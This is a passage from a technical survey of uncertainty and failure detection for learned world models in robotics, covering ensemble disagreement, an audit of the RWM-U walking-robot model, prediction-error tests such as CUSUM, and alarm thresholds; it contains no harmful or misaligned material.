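r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a),

where u is an uncertainty estimate from an ensemble for action a in state s, and λ is a weight that the engineer chooses. With λ = 1, an action that promises a reward of 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.8 is worth 0.7, less than one that promises 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, interprets the penalty as a bound on the model's one-step error in the states that the policy visits.

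MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, uses a threshold instead. It marks a state-action pair as unknown if the largest difference between any two members' predictions, maxᵢⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖, exceeds the threshold. In the model, every unknown pair leads to a halt state with a large negative reward and no exit. The halt state resembles the extra state in Kearns and Singh's E3, but MOReL identifies unknown pairs by disagreement rather than visit counts, and it uses the halt state to keep the policy away from them.

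*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) introduced RWM-U, a world model for walking robots, under the name RWM-O. The method subtracts the disagreement among five predictors, weighted by λ, from the reward. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards inside the model but failed badly outside it, and some could not walk at all. With λ at 2 or above, policies were too conservative. With a suitable value in between, the team trained a policy that it deployed on a real robot.

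These methods use disagreement only during training, to shape the policy. A detector can also compute it while the agent acts, and engineers have used it to override risky actions, as in the safety filter UNISafe, or to ask a human for help.

### How the members can be wrong together

Disagreement measures differences between models, so it cannot reveal an error that they all share. In the earlier example of lines that predict slip, the true slip might be x + 0.1x² centimetres. This curve is nearly straight on ordinary slopes, where the best line is close to x + 0.1. At x = 5, the true slip is 7.5 cm and the lines predict about 5.1 cm, an error of 2.4 cm. With 100 recordings per line, the spread there is 0.51 cm, about a fifth of the error. With 10,000 recordings, the spread falls to 0.051 cm but the error stays the same, so more data from ordinary slopes makes the lines agree more closely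 on the steep slope without making them more accurate there.

Neural networks are more flexible than lines, but copies of one architecture still tend to extrapolate in similar ways. They also share any fault in their training data. If a sensor read tilt too low in every recording, all five members would learn to under-predict it. Shared errors may also explain why disagreement was the weakest of Yu and colleagues' three filters in simulation. Their driving models hardly responded to steering, and if every member predicts the same safe future whatever the command, disagreement stays low.

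Disagreement also can't signal a change until the change has affected the robot's readings, because in RWM-U, as in other such models, it depends only on past observations and actions. Until the walking robot slips on the wet leaves, its history may be the same as on dry ground, in which case the five forecasts and their disagreement are the same too. Once the foot slips, the slip becomes part of the history the models use to predict, and disagreement may rise if that history is unlike the training data.

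### An audit of a walking robot's world model

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, preprint, November 2026) examines how well RWM-U's disagreement tracks its errors. Li and colleagues had reported that disagreement closely followed the trend of the prediction error, and proposed it as a measure of how far to trust the model. Singh rebuilt the model and confirmed that its outputs, losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code. He then tested the released model on ten simulated 20-second recordings of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints, trotting on flat ground.

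These recordings yield 20 independent test runs. In each, the model received 32 steps of recorded history and then ran forward on its own predictions for up to 368 steps, with the robot's recorded commands as input. At 50 steps per second, the 100 steps that RWM-U uses in policy training last two seconds.

The evidence is narrow. Singh worked alone and used no hardware, and no independent group has reproduced the results. The release does not identify the model's training data, which may have included the test recordings. Those recordings contain only one gait and no falls, so they test disagreement during familiar walking, not in a new situation.

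Within those limits, disagreement ranked errors well. Its rank correlation with error at 100 steps was 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. This is partly because errors tend to grow during any rollout, so a simple step counter would also correlate with them. But Singh found that disagreement ranked errors better than the counter at every horizon from eight steps on. When he held both the run and the number of steps fixed, a correlation of 0.42 remained.

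The spread between the models' predictions was far too small. If a predicted standard deviation is correct and the errors are Gaussian, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the forecast. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times larger at one step, 31 times at 100 steps, and 42 times at 368 steps.

Singh traces this to three causes. One is that the spread is already too small at the first step, before any errors have accumulated. The squared error at that step was 174 times what the spread implied for the released model, and 7.6 times for similar five-member models that Singh trained.

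The five members are also far from independent, because they share about 89% of each member's parameters. RWM-U passes the history through one recurrent network (the trunk), and five small output networks (the heads) turn the result into forecasts. The heads can therefore disagree only about information already in the trunk's output, and Singh notes earlier work showing that heads on a shared trunk understate disagreement. Five models he trained separately were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, but still far too confident.

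The remaining cause is that, when the released code runs the model forward, it averages the five forecasts at each step and feeds the average back to every head, which prevents differences from building up. Suppose two heads differ by 0.1° per step, always in the same direction. Running separately, they would be about 10° apart after 100 steps. If both restart from their average at every step, they are never more than 0.1° apart. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

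The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty failed for a simpler reason. RWM-U trains each head's variance by drawing a random sample from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the outcome. The expected value of this loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest when σ = 0, however noisy the robot is. In the released model, each head's one-step error was 1,827 times its predicted standard deviation. Li and colleagues had taken the low values to mean that the environment had little randomness. Training with the standard likelihood loss kept the variance from collapsing, but it then hardly changed from one input to another. This did not affect the policy, because the reward includes the disagreement between heads but not their predicted variance.

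Singh also tried correcting the spread after training by multiplying it by a separate factor for each horizon. He fitted the factors on nine recordings and tested them on the tenth. On the released model, this brought one-sigma coverage within ten percentage points of the target at all six horizons he examined. Large errors were still too common, with two-sigma coverage of 84% instead of 95% at 100 steps. The results were mixed for models tested on recordings that were definitely absent from their training data.

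The wrong scale matters more in a reward penalty than in a run-time alarm that computes one-step disagreement from fresh readings at every step. In the penalty, λ can correct for a constant factor, but no single λ can correct for one that grows from 6.6 to 31 during a rollout. The alarm mainly needs the ranking to be right, because its threshold can correct for a constant factor. However, the audit supports the ranking only for ordinary trotting, and a multiplier fitted to that gait might be wrong on mud.

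### Failed alarms and policies that left the data

Singh also looked for a signal that could show, during a rollout, when the model's forecast had become worse than assuming that nothing changes. One candidate was whether the predicted joint angles moved as the predicted joint speeds implied. Its AUROC was 0.54, with a 95% interval of 0.40 to 0.68, which includes chance. Another was how quickly two nearly identical copies of the simulation diverged. Its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.64 for the step count alone.

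He used disagreement, rescaled to correct its size, to decide when to reset the rollout to the robot's true state, and did not measure its AUROC. Resetting the same number of times on a fixed schedule gave lower error. The physical check also did worse than the schedule, by about 10%. These results concern errors that build up while a model runs without new observations, so they are only indirect evidence about an alarm on a robot that reads its sensors at every step.

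The audit gives an example of a policy exploiting a bad model. Singh trained policies inside three simulators he had built from the recordings, each with a single network and therefore no disagreement penalty. All three policies had higher predicted returns (3.79 to 5.13) than a policy trained in the released model (2.07). In a separate physics simulation that Singh built by hand, the three policies fell in every episode, while the policy from the released model fell in 10% of episodes.

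The failed policies had moved far outside the recorded data. Their imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from it than those of Li and colleagues' own policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released model. The recordings contained no falls, so the simulators had no examples to learn from, and at most 0.2% of imagined episodes ended in a fall.

Adding a disagreement penalty did not produce a walking policy. Singh rebuilt the simulator with five heads on the same data and trained two policies in it. One stood still and the other fell in every episode. He then trained simulators from scratch on up to six million steps from his physics model. While Li and colleagues' policy walked inside these simulators, their heads disagreed by 1.08 to 2.04 on average, compared with 0.46 for the released model. In the simulator trained on all six million steps, with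 the same λ, a policy learned to end each imagined episode almost at once, because the penalty for continuing outweighed any reward for walking. Singh acknowledges that he had scaled the data differently from Li and colleagues and trained these simulators too briefly, so their poor quality may have contributed as much to the failure as the penalty did.

Disagreement worked better as a test of whole simulators. Singh took the released model and 18 copies that he had trained further, ran Li and colleagues' policy in each, and ranked the 19 simulators by average disagreement. This ranking closely matched a ranking by how well new policies trained in each simulator could walk, and matched it better than a ranking by prediction error eight steps ahead did. He cautions that disagreement may have measured only how far each copy had moved from the released model, since all 19 had the same origin.

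### Latent models that drift back to familiar states

RWM-U predicts quantities that sensors measure directly, such as joint angles. For models of this kind, disagreement between ensemble members has been a reasonably good indicator of error. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies, including earlier work by Frauenknecht, in which disagreement at single steps was informative about the error that accumulates over a rollout. A plausible explanation is that a prediction error takes the rollout further from the training data, where the members differ more, so error and disagreement grow together.

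*Biased Dreams* tests whether the same holds for world models that work from images. Dreamer, a widely used family of such models, compresses images and past actions into a latent state and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The policy then trains on rollouts of these predictions. Berger and colleagues trained two versions of Dreamer's latent model, one with continuous and one with categorical latent variables, five times each on four simulated control tasks. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move.

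The experiment had these steps:

1. Train five extra networks to predict the next latent state, and use the differences between their predicted distributions as the disagreement.
2. Collect rollouts of 50 steps from 1,000 random starting states for each trained model.
3. From the states in these rollouts, select the ten with the lowest disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar.
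4. Start ten new rollouts from each selected state, with the model running on its own predictions.
5. Decode the predicted body positions from the latent states, run the same actions in the real simulation, and measure the distance between the two.

Prediction error grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement between the models stayed low in the rollouts from familiar states. In the rollouts from unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same level, even though the predicted body positions kept moving away from the true ones. A detector based on disagreement would have signaled a return to safety in these rollouts while the predictions were getting worse.

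Berger and colleagues explain this with an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions pull the latent state back towards regions that the training data cover well. For example, a world model of this kind for the walking robot, run forward from an odd posture on a mud bank, might predict that the robot soon resumes its usual trot. The training data cover the trot well, so all five members would agree about what follows, even though the real robot is still sliding. The models in the study also overestimated the reward in such rollouts, possibly because the familiar regions were those a well-trained policy visited while performing well.

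For comparison, Berger and colleagues plotted rollouts for a similar cheetah from an ensemble that predicts directly measured states. From unfamiliar states, the ensemble's predictions became unstable and its members disagreed strongly, which at least makes the failure visible. They describe these plots, which reduce many dimensions to two, as observations, not definitive findings. They also note that the decoder recovers body positions imperfectly and that they have no formal account of the attractor. They suspect the attractor arises from how such latent models learn, in which case a better uncertainty estimate alone would not remove it.

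The unfamiliar states were chosen because they had the highest disagreement, so disagreement would probably have declined somewhat afterward even without an attractor. This selection effect would not explain why the error kept growing, and disagreement also failed to reflect the growing error in rollouts from familiar states. The unfamiliar states came from the agents' own rollouts in an unchanged simulation, so the experiment did not involve a new object or a change in the dynamics.

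The initially high error from unfamiliar states fell when the model updated its latent state from the true images at each step. A run-time detector that uses predictions one step ahead of the latest image is therefore less exposed to the attractor than one that uses predictions many steps ahead. It still depends on the encoder to represent whatever is unusual in the image.

### Video models too large for an ensemble

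World models that generate video can have billions of parameters, which makes it very expensive to train and run several of them. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, therefore attach a smaller network, or probe, to a single video model. For each small part of the predicted video's latent representation, the probe outputs the probability q that the error is below some limit. One way they train it is with the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is 1 if the prediction was accurate and 0 if not. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

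p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest at q = p. The probe thus does best by reporting the true probability.

Mei and colleagues tested three versions on recordings of a robot arm handling objects and found low calibration errors in all of them. But good calibration alone does not make a probe useful for detecting errors. If 80% of parts are accurate, a probe that always outputs 80% is perfectly calibrated but cannot locate any errors. The correlations between stated confidence and actual error were fairly weak for two of the versions, at −0.37 and −0.17, where −1 would be ideal. The third version's correlation had the wrong sign until the researchers restricted the comparison to smaller errors, which brought it to −0.13.

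They also recorded 50 runs on a real arm in a toy kitchen under five kinds of unfamiliar conditions: new background objects, different lighting, more clutter, new target objects or arrangements, and a gripper with a towel or toy attached. In the examples they show, the probe assigned low confidence to the parts of the video that went wrong. All five changes were visible, and the researchers chose gripper attachments that would not noticeably alter the robot's dynamics. The theoretical calibration guarantee also covers only the training distribution, because the probe learns from the video model's errors there.

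Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, use signals that need no extra training. They define a hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen. They attribute hallucinations mainly to gaps in the training data and look for them in a world model with 350 million parameters, trained on video from 200 simulated control tasks. Their three signals are:

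- **Round-trip residual:** decode the predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encode the image again, and measure the change, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖.
- **Flow instability:** measure how much the prediction still moves during the later steps of the procedure that turns random noise into the next latent state.
- **Inter-seed variance:** repeat that procedure from different random noise and measure the spread of the results.

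Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three signals. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the predicted video, which they measured as its improvement over repeating the last frame.

Some of this success may reflect how hard different scenes are to predict. When used to identify sequences where the model did no better than repeating the last frame, the signals had AUROCs of 0.919 to 0.939, but scene motion alone reached 0.927. The signals had a clearer advantage in identifying cases where the model ignored the action, with AUROCs of 0.868 to 0.887 against 0.803 for motion. Ignoring the action resembles the failure in Yu and colleagues' driving models.

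Inter-seed variance measures how much one trained model's predictions change with the sampling noise, whereas ensemble disagreement compares separately trained models. Hansen and Wang describe inter-seed variance as epistemic uncertainty, but it can be high even where the model has plenty of data. For example, if the model has learned that gravel makes the robot's tilt unpredictable, different noise will produce different tilts there. The variance may also be low where the model has learned a confident but wrong prediction. Training a second model from different initial weights could reveal some of those errors, but resampling from the first model could not.

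There is some evidence that the round-trip residual is higher when a task is unfamiliar. On a test set from ten tasks absent from the original training data, the residual averaged 3.86 after scaling for motion, and the model reconstructed the images poorly. After further training with 50 recordings per task from each of several sources, the residual fell to 0.98. However, the encoder can replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. In an example from Hansen and Wang, the model reconstructs a new maze with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. If the model then predicts a next state that is consistent with the wrong maze, the round trip may leave that prediction almost unchanged, and the residual would be low.

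## Prediction error: comparing the model's forecast with what happened

A detector can compute prediction error only after it sees the outcome of an action, whereas it can compute a novelty score or ensemble disagreement before the agent acts. At each step, the model forecasts the next observation from past observations and the chosen action. The agent then acts, and the detector scores the gap between the forecast and the actual observation.

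Prediction error depends on what happened, so it can reveal changed dynamics in a state that looks familiar. On wet leaves, the walking robot's novelty score and ensemble disagreement may both stay low until it slips. Once the foot slides, every forecast in the ensemble is wrong, so prediction error rises even if the forecasts agree.

The simplest score divides the error by its normal spread:

z = (x − x̂) / σ,

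where x̂ is the forecast, x is the observation, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in normal operation. If the model forecasts a tilt of 5°, σ is 0.5° and the robot tilts by 7°, then z = 4. Independent Gaussian errors would exceed 4 in either direction about once in 16,000 steps, or every five minutes at fifty steps a second. With several sensors, r is the list of errors and S is their covariance matrix in normal operation, and the score is rᵀ S⁻¹ r. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance applied to the errors instead of the inputs.

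### Adding up small errors

Slightly slippery ground may never cause a large error in a single step. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, looks for small errors that keep pointing in the same direction. It starts at S₀ = 0 and updates a running sum,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k),

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k at each step makes the sum tend back to zero while the errors are normal. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, catches errors in the other direction.

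Suppose z measures how much further the robot's foot slides than the model forecast, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The robot reaches wet leaves at step 3.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled error z | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Running sum S | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.2 |

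Every error is below 2, and even an error of 2 would be unremarkable on dry ground. But the sum passes 5 at step 9, the robot's seventh step on the leaves.

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every 940 steps at h = 5, or every 19 seconds for this robot. At h = 10, false alarms are about 150 times rarer, while the average delay in detecting a slip of this size only rises from about 7.5 steps to 14. A real robot's errors probably repeat with its gait, so its false-alarm rate could be much higher.

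The choice of k also assumes that the average error after the change will exceed k. If it is smaller, the sum still tends back to zero and the test becomes slow and unreliable. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System* (Gardille and Ahmad, 2023) also looks for a bias in the model's behaviour under subtle changes of dynamics, and reports encouraging but preliminary results in the CARLA driving simulator.

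### A benchmark of altered sensors and dynamics

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, combined CUSUM with a forecasting model called a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN). The network keeps a memory of past observations and predicts a range of possible values for each sensor. Its input includes a fraction τ, and it learns to output the value q that the next reading y will stay below with probability τ. The basic loss for learning such a value is

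τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) otherwise.

With τ = 0.9, the loss penalizes guessing too low nine times as heavily as guessing too high by the same amount, so the best q is the 90th percentile. Danesh and Fern used a smoothed version of this loss. Feeding the network random values of τ yields random samples from its forecast. They drew eight samples from each of five models, and the score was the average absolute difference between the 40 samples and the actual reading.

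For the benchmark, they trained a policy in each of seven simulated environments, ranging from balancing a pole to running on four legs. They recorded 10,000 normal runs per environment and 1,000 runs for each of eight anomalies. The anomaly began at a random time in each run. Four anomalies affected the sensors: random noise, readings stuck at zero, readings multiplied by a constant, and slow drift. The other four were wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and changes to the agent's body or motors. They kept the anomalies mild enough that the policy did not fail soon after they began, because a fall is trivial to detect and an alarm should come before it.

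RIQN's average AUROC for sensor anomalies was at least 0.97 in six of the seven environments. For altered dynamics, it was between 0.78 and 0.87. Alarms came after about three to seven steps on average, but 7% to 17% of normal steps also raised an alarm. On the walking robot, that would mean three to nine false alarms a second. Danesh and Fern acknowledge that this is too many for practical use and call for improvement by orders of magnitude.

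The comparisons suggest that both memory and the use of several models improve detection. Replacing the recurrent memory with a fixed window of past observations lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.78 in one environment and from 0.87 to 0.80 in another. Using one model instead of five lowered AUROC by 3 to 8 percentage points across the seven environments.

### Taking the closest of many forecasts

When a model forecasts a single value, normal variation can show up as prediction error. Suppose a loose stone either holds, leaving the robot tilted by 3°, or rolls, leaving it tilted by 9°. A model that predicts the average, 6°, is wrong by 3° every time, although nothing unusual has happened.

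Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, deal with this by scoring only the closest of many sampled forecasts. Their detector works in these steps:

1. Record the trained policy in its normal environment, and train five networks to predict the mean and variance of the next state from the current state and action.
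2. At each step, draw 200 possible next states from each network.
3. Observe the next state s and compute the mean squared error of all 1,000 samples over its n variables.
4. Use the smallest error as the score:

score = minⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ (ŝⱼᵢ − sᵢ)².

The detector therefore accepts an outcome if any sampled forecast comes close to it. With unlimited samples, some forecast would land near almost any outcome, so the score would approach zero even for abnormal outcomes. Haider and colleagues did not observe this with 1,000 samples.

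They tested the detector on a pole-balancing cart, a running cheetah, and two robot arms, one pushing an object and the other reaching for a target. Partway through each run, they changed the body's mass, altered the motor commands, or applied an outside force. The table gives the AUROC for severe changes.

| Detector | Cart and pole | Cheetah | Pushing arm | Reaching arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, states only | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
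| Nearest neighbours, with actions | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| RIQN | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Smallest sampled error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The cart and pole are the clearest example of prediction error detecting a change that a novelty score can miss. The policy corrected for the disturbances so well that the cart stayed among familiar states, which a novelty score would not flag as unusual. Comparing the sampled forecasts with what happened still showed that the same command now had a different effect. But the policy's reward fell by only 2%, so the agent was arguably still inside its competence region and did not need to stop.

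When the changes were only about 1%, AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.58, but the reward also changed by at most 1%, so Haider and colleagues reasonably accept these misses. They also tried scoring by the variance of the samples alone, without the actual outcome, and AUROC reached only 0.48 to 0.74. They suspect that the networks often made similar, confident mistakes in abnormal states, and disagreement between networks cannot reveal an error they share.

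Haider and colleagues could not reproduce RIQN's published results, so the comparison with it is less certain. Their detector did about as well as the published RIQN figures on four of Danesh and Fern's sensor faults. A detector with a high AUROC could still make a poor alarm. Setting the threshold at the largest error in held-out normal data worked well for the cart but poorly for the cheetah, whose longer recordings contained more extreme errors.

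### Surprise in a learned latent state

For camera images, comparing every pixel gives weight to details that may not matter. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, instead compare latent states in a version of Dreamer. At each step, Dreamer predicts a distribution for the latent state z from its history h, then updates that distribution with the new image x. The more the image changes the distribution, the worse the forecast was. They measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

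D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log (P(z) / Q(z)),

which is zero when P and Q are the same.

Their detector raises an alarm when the following inequality fails, where P = p(z | h, x) is the updated distribution and h₀ is an empty history:

D(P ‖ p(z | h)) ≤ D(P ‖ p(z | h₀)) − D(P ‖ p(z | h₀, x)).

The left side is the forecast error. The right side is the limit, which measures how much the image alone helps identify the latent state when the history is missing. Suppose the forecast error is 0.2, the divergence with neither history nor image is 6, and the divergence with only the image is 1.5. The limit is then 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so there is no alarm. If an unfamiliar image raises the forecast error to 5 and the image-only divergence to 3, the limit falls to 6 − 3 = 3 and the alarm goes off.

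The method needs no hand-tuned threshold. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to tuning one because it requires guessing how large the change will be, which isn't possible when the change is unforeseen. The inequality doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate, but in their tests the rate was at most 1% in every normal environment. RIQN's rate averaged about 30%, although they ran it on images, while Danesh and Fern had used it on at most 28 sensor values.

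Detection was nearly immediate for some visible changes. When cars in the Atari game Freeway became invisible, AUROC was at least 0.99. In a boxing game, a change called OneArm gave an AUROC of 0.71 and took 53 steps to detect on average. Results for physical changes varied widely. Altered friction gave an AUROC of at least 0.96 for a walking figure, but altered damping gave about 0.51 for a four-legged runner, with average delays of 90 and 113 steps. Although its false-alarm rates were low, the detector could not reliably find every important change in dynamics.

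### Detecting a robot's dropped cable

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, built a failure detector for a two-armed robot plugging cables into machines in a data centre. A technician controlled the robot remotely. The world model used a large pretrained network from NVIDIA to compress camera images, so it needed fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters. It learned only from successful runs and predicted a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the next latent state.

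Ward and colleagues compared two scores from this model, forecast error and uncertainty (the average predicted standard deviation). They smoothed each score over 50 steps and classified each recording by the highest smoothed value. They set the thresholds using successful runs, aiming for at most 15% false alarms.

| Score | Successful runs accepted | Failures detected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
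| Model uncertainty | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |
| Prediction error | 88.3% | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Normalizing flow | 86.8% | 91.3% | 89.3% |
| Autoencoder distance | 80.7% | 55.2% | 66.4% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |

Model uncertainty did best, and the normalizing flow slightly outperformed prediction error. But the test set contained only seven successes and nine failures. The figures are averages over 32 choices of calibration data, and uncertainty and prediction error differed by less than one detected failure. The test also classified complete recordings, so it did not measure how early an alarm would have come.

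Ward and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may work better than prediction error because a forecast can be right by chance even in an unfamiliar situation. For example, if the model predicts a wide range of outcomes because it has never encountered a tangled cable, the cable may still end up near the middle of that range. In their example, uncertainty also rose before the cable fell, while the grippers still visibly held it.

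Haider and colleagues found the opposite ranking, but their uncertainty score combined samples from several models, whereas the score here came from a single network. They also tested 100 runs per disturbance, so their evidence on altered dynamics is stronger. Ward and colleagues examined friction in a separate simulation of pushing a T-shaped block. Uncertainty was generally higher when they halved or removed the friction, and also when they changed the block's colour. They acknowledge that harmless visual changes could cause false alarms.

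A score can also combine the observed outcome with the model's uncertainty. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) observes that error against a single forecast may penalise valid variation, while uncertainty alone ignores what actually happened. In its tests, a score for how well the observed change fitted the world model did better than either measure computed from the same model.

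Other detectors are separate networks trained to recognise failures from the world model's internal state. *Foresight* (2026) uses recordings labelled as successes or failures, while *FARM* (2026) keeps the world model frozen and trains only the detector with labels. Labels can help a detector catch subtle failures that resemble known ones, but they give less reason to trust it on new kinds of failure.

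### Using prediction error to distrust a safety calculation

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, used prediction error to decide when a drone should stop trusting its own safety calculation. The drone learned to follow a changing target height while a safety controller kept it away from the floor and ceiling. Its model predicted vertical acceleration from the motor command, and the residual was

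d = measured acceleration − predicted acceleration.

A Gaussian process estimated d for each combination of height and speed and gave a range likely to contain it. The safety calculation then found the states from which the drone could avoid the floor and ceiling even if d took the worst value in that range. The learning controller could take any action inside this safe set, but the safety controller took over at the edge.

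This calculation took about two seconds, too long to repeat after every measurement. The drone therefore checked between updates whether its range for d was still believable. If new measurements give d an estimated mean m and standard deviation s, and the range is ±2 m/s², the probability that d lies inside it is

λ = Φ((2 − m) / s) − Φ((−2 − m) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With s = 0.5, λ is above 0.99 when m = 0, about 0.84 when m = 1.5, and 0.5 when m = 2. The safety controller also takes over when λ falls below a chosen limit, even if the drone is well inside the calculated safe set.

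Fisac and colleagues tested this by switching on a fan that the model did not include. The fan stood on the ground, so its effect grew as the drone descended. The drone struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it the safety controller kept the drone out of the affected region. In another flight, the drone calculated an overly permissive safe set from only ten seconds of data. Measurements soon fell outside the new range, and the safety controller intervened until the drone corrected the set using more data.

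These were single demonstrations with a model of only two variables, height and vertical speed. The drone also had some warning, because the fan's disturbance was weaker higher up. A sudden gust near the ground might have left no time to climb. Still, the experiment shows how an error signal can protect against a disturbance that designers left out of the model, provided its first effects are mild and the safety controller still works. Some later safety filters gradually widen their safety margins as prediction error grows.

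### When the error is late, noisy or absent

On the rotten boardwalk, the first large prediction error comes when the plank breaks. Forecasting further ahead doesn't solve this, because the detector still has to wait for the outcome. The robot could instead press lightly on each plank before stepping on it, so that a weak plank produces a small, informative error rather than a possible fall. But it would have to know when such caution was worthwhile. Computing time can add to the delay. *Foresight* lists the computational demands and latency of large world models as a limitation for fast control. Ward and colleagues' methods ran at more than nine scores a second, which may be too slow for a robot making fifty decisions a second.

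Randomness in the outcome also makes prediction error harder to interpret. If the model's mean forecast is off by b and the outcome has random variance σ², the expected squared error is b² + σ². A detector can subtract σ² from the squared error or divide by it, but the same b is still harder to detect when σ is larger. An extra slide of 2 cm is four standard deviations on a lawn where σ = 0.5 cm, but one on gravel where σ = 2 cm. If the errors are independent, the robot has to average 16 steps on gravel to get as much evidence as it gets from one step on the lawn.

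Dividing the error by the predicted noise also requires the model to estimate that noise correctly. In the released ANYmal D model, the predicted noise had collapsed almost to zero, so dividing by it would have made ordinary errors look extreme. *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chobanov, 2023) notes that earlier research had concentrated on noise-free environments with deterministic transitions. Good results in those environments are therefore a poor guide to performance on gravel.

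Prediction error also tells us little when the agent is barely acting. A robot standing on wet leaves can predict perfectly that it will stay where it is without learning how the ground will respond to a step. Ward and colleagues' uncertainty score had a similar weakness. It returned to normal after the robot dropped its cable and the cable left the camera's view. The low score was correct about the robot's movements but did not show that the task had failed.

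Repetitive training can also cause false alarms. In one test, Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in a small maze. The agent had always crossed the maze from left to right, so its world model's training data included few views of the back of an open door. When the agent turned around, the detector often flagged the door instead of the disabled goal. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 49% to 91%.

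Prediction error can miss slow drift because the model starts each forecast from the latest observation. If a tilt sensor drifts by 0.0002° per step at 50 steps per second, it is wrong by 6° after ten minutes. But the drift adds only 0.0002° between consecutive readings, so one-step forecasts may remain accurate. They become inaccurate only if the offset makes the robot's movements inconsistent with the model's physics. An alarm threshold that adapts to recent errors, as in adaptive conformal inference, can also miss a slow change because the threshold rises with the errors.

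Forecasting several steps ahead gives drift more time to accumulate. In Danesh and Fern's tests, forecasts of 10 or 20 steps detected sensor drift significantly better than one-step forecasts, but they were worse at detecting sensors stuck at zero, and their alarms generally came later. A detector could run both short and long forecasts, but at the drift rate above, only 0.004° of drift accumulates over 20 steps, so a second sensor would be a more dependable check.

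## Setting the alarm threshold and what its guarantees cover

Novelty, disagreement and prediction error all need a threshold before a robot can act on them, and a threshold low enough to catch most failures also causes false alarms. The expected number of false alarms depends on how often the detector runs and how rarely the agent fails.

### How many alarms are false

Suppose a monitor checks the walking robot 20 times a second and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step. An hour contains 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 steps, so the monitor raises 72 false alarms an hour on average. Reducing that to one an hour would require a rate of about 0.0014% per step. The alarms would probably come in clusters because consecutive readings resemble each other, but the average would stay the same.

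Researchers who test robots on short tasks often measure false alarms per run instead. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines the false-alarm rate as the probability that the monitor fires at any point during a successful run. If steps were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step would cause at least one false alarm in 33% of successful 400-step runs. The paper averages detection time only over the failures that the monitor catches, so a monitor can have a short average detection time even if it misses all the difficult failures.

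How rarely episodes leave the competence region matters as much as the number of steps. Suppose one episode in 1,000 leaves it, and a detector catches 95% of these episodes and falsely flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 leave the region and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900, so 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%. Catching all 100 would hardly change this figure, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

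In this example, 91% of alarms are false, or about 10.5 for each correct one. The detector is still worth using if a correct alarm prevents more than 10.5 times the loss that a false one causes. That is true for a robot that loses a minute to each needless stop and a day to each fall, but it may not be true for a robot that can't safely stop where it is.

### Split conformal prediction

Many recent detectors set their thresholds by conformal prediction, which bounds the rate of false alarms provided that new data resemble the old. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has these steps:

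1. Record n runs in which the agent performed acceptably, and keep them out of the detector's training data.
2. Give each run a single score, such as the highest novelty score it reached at any step.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
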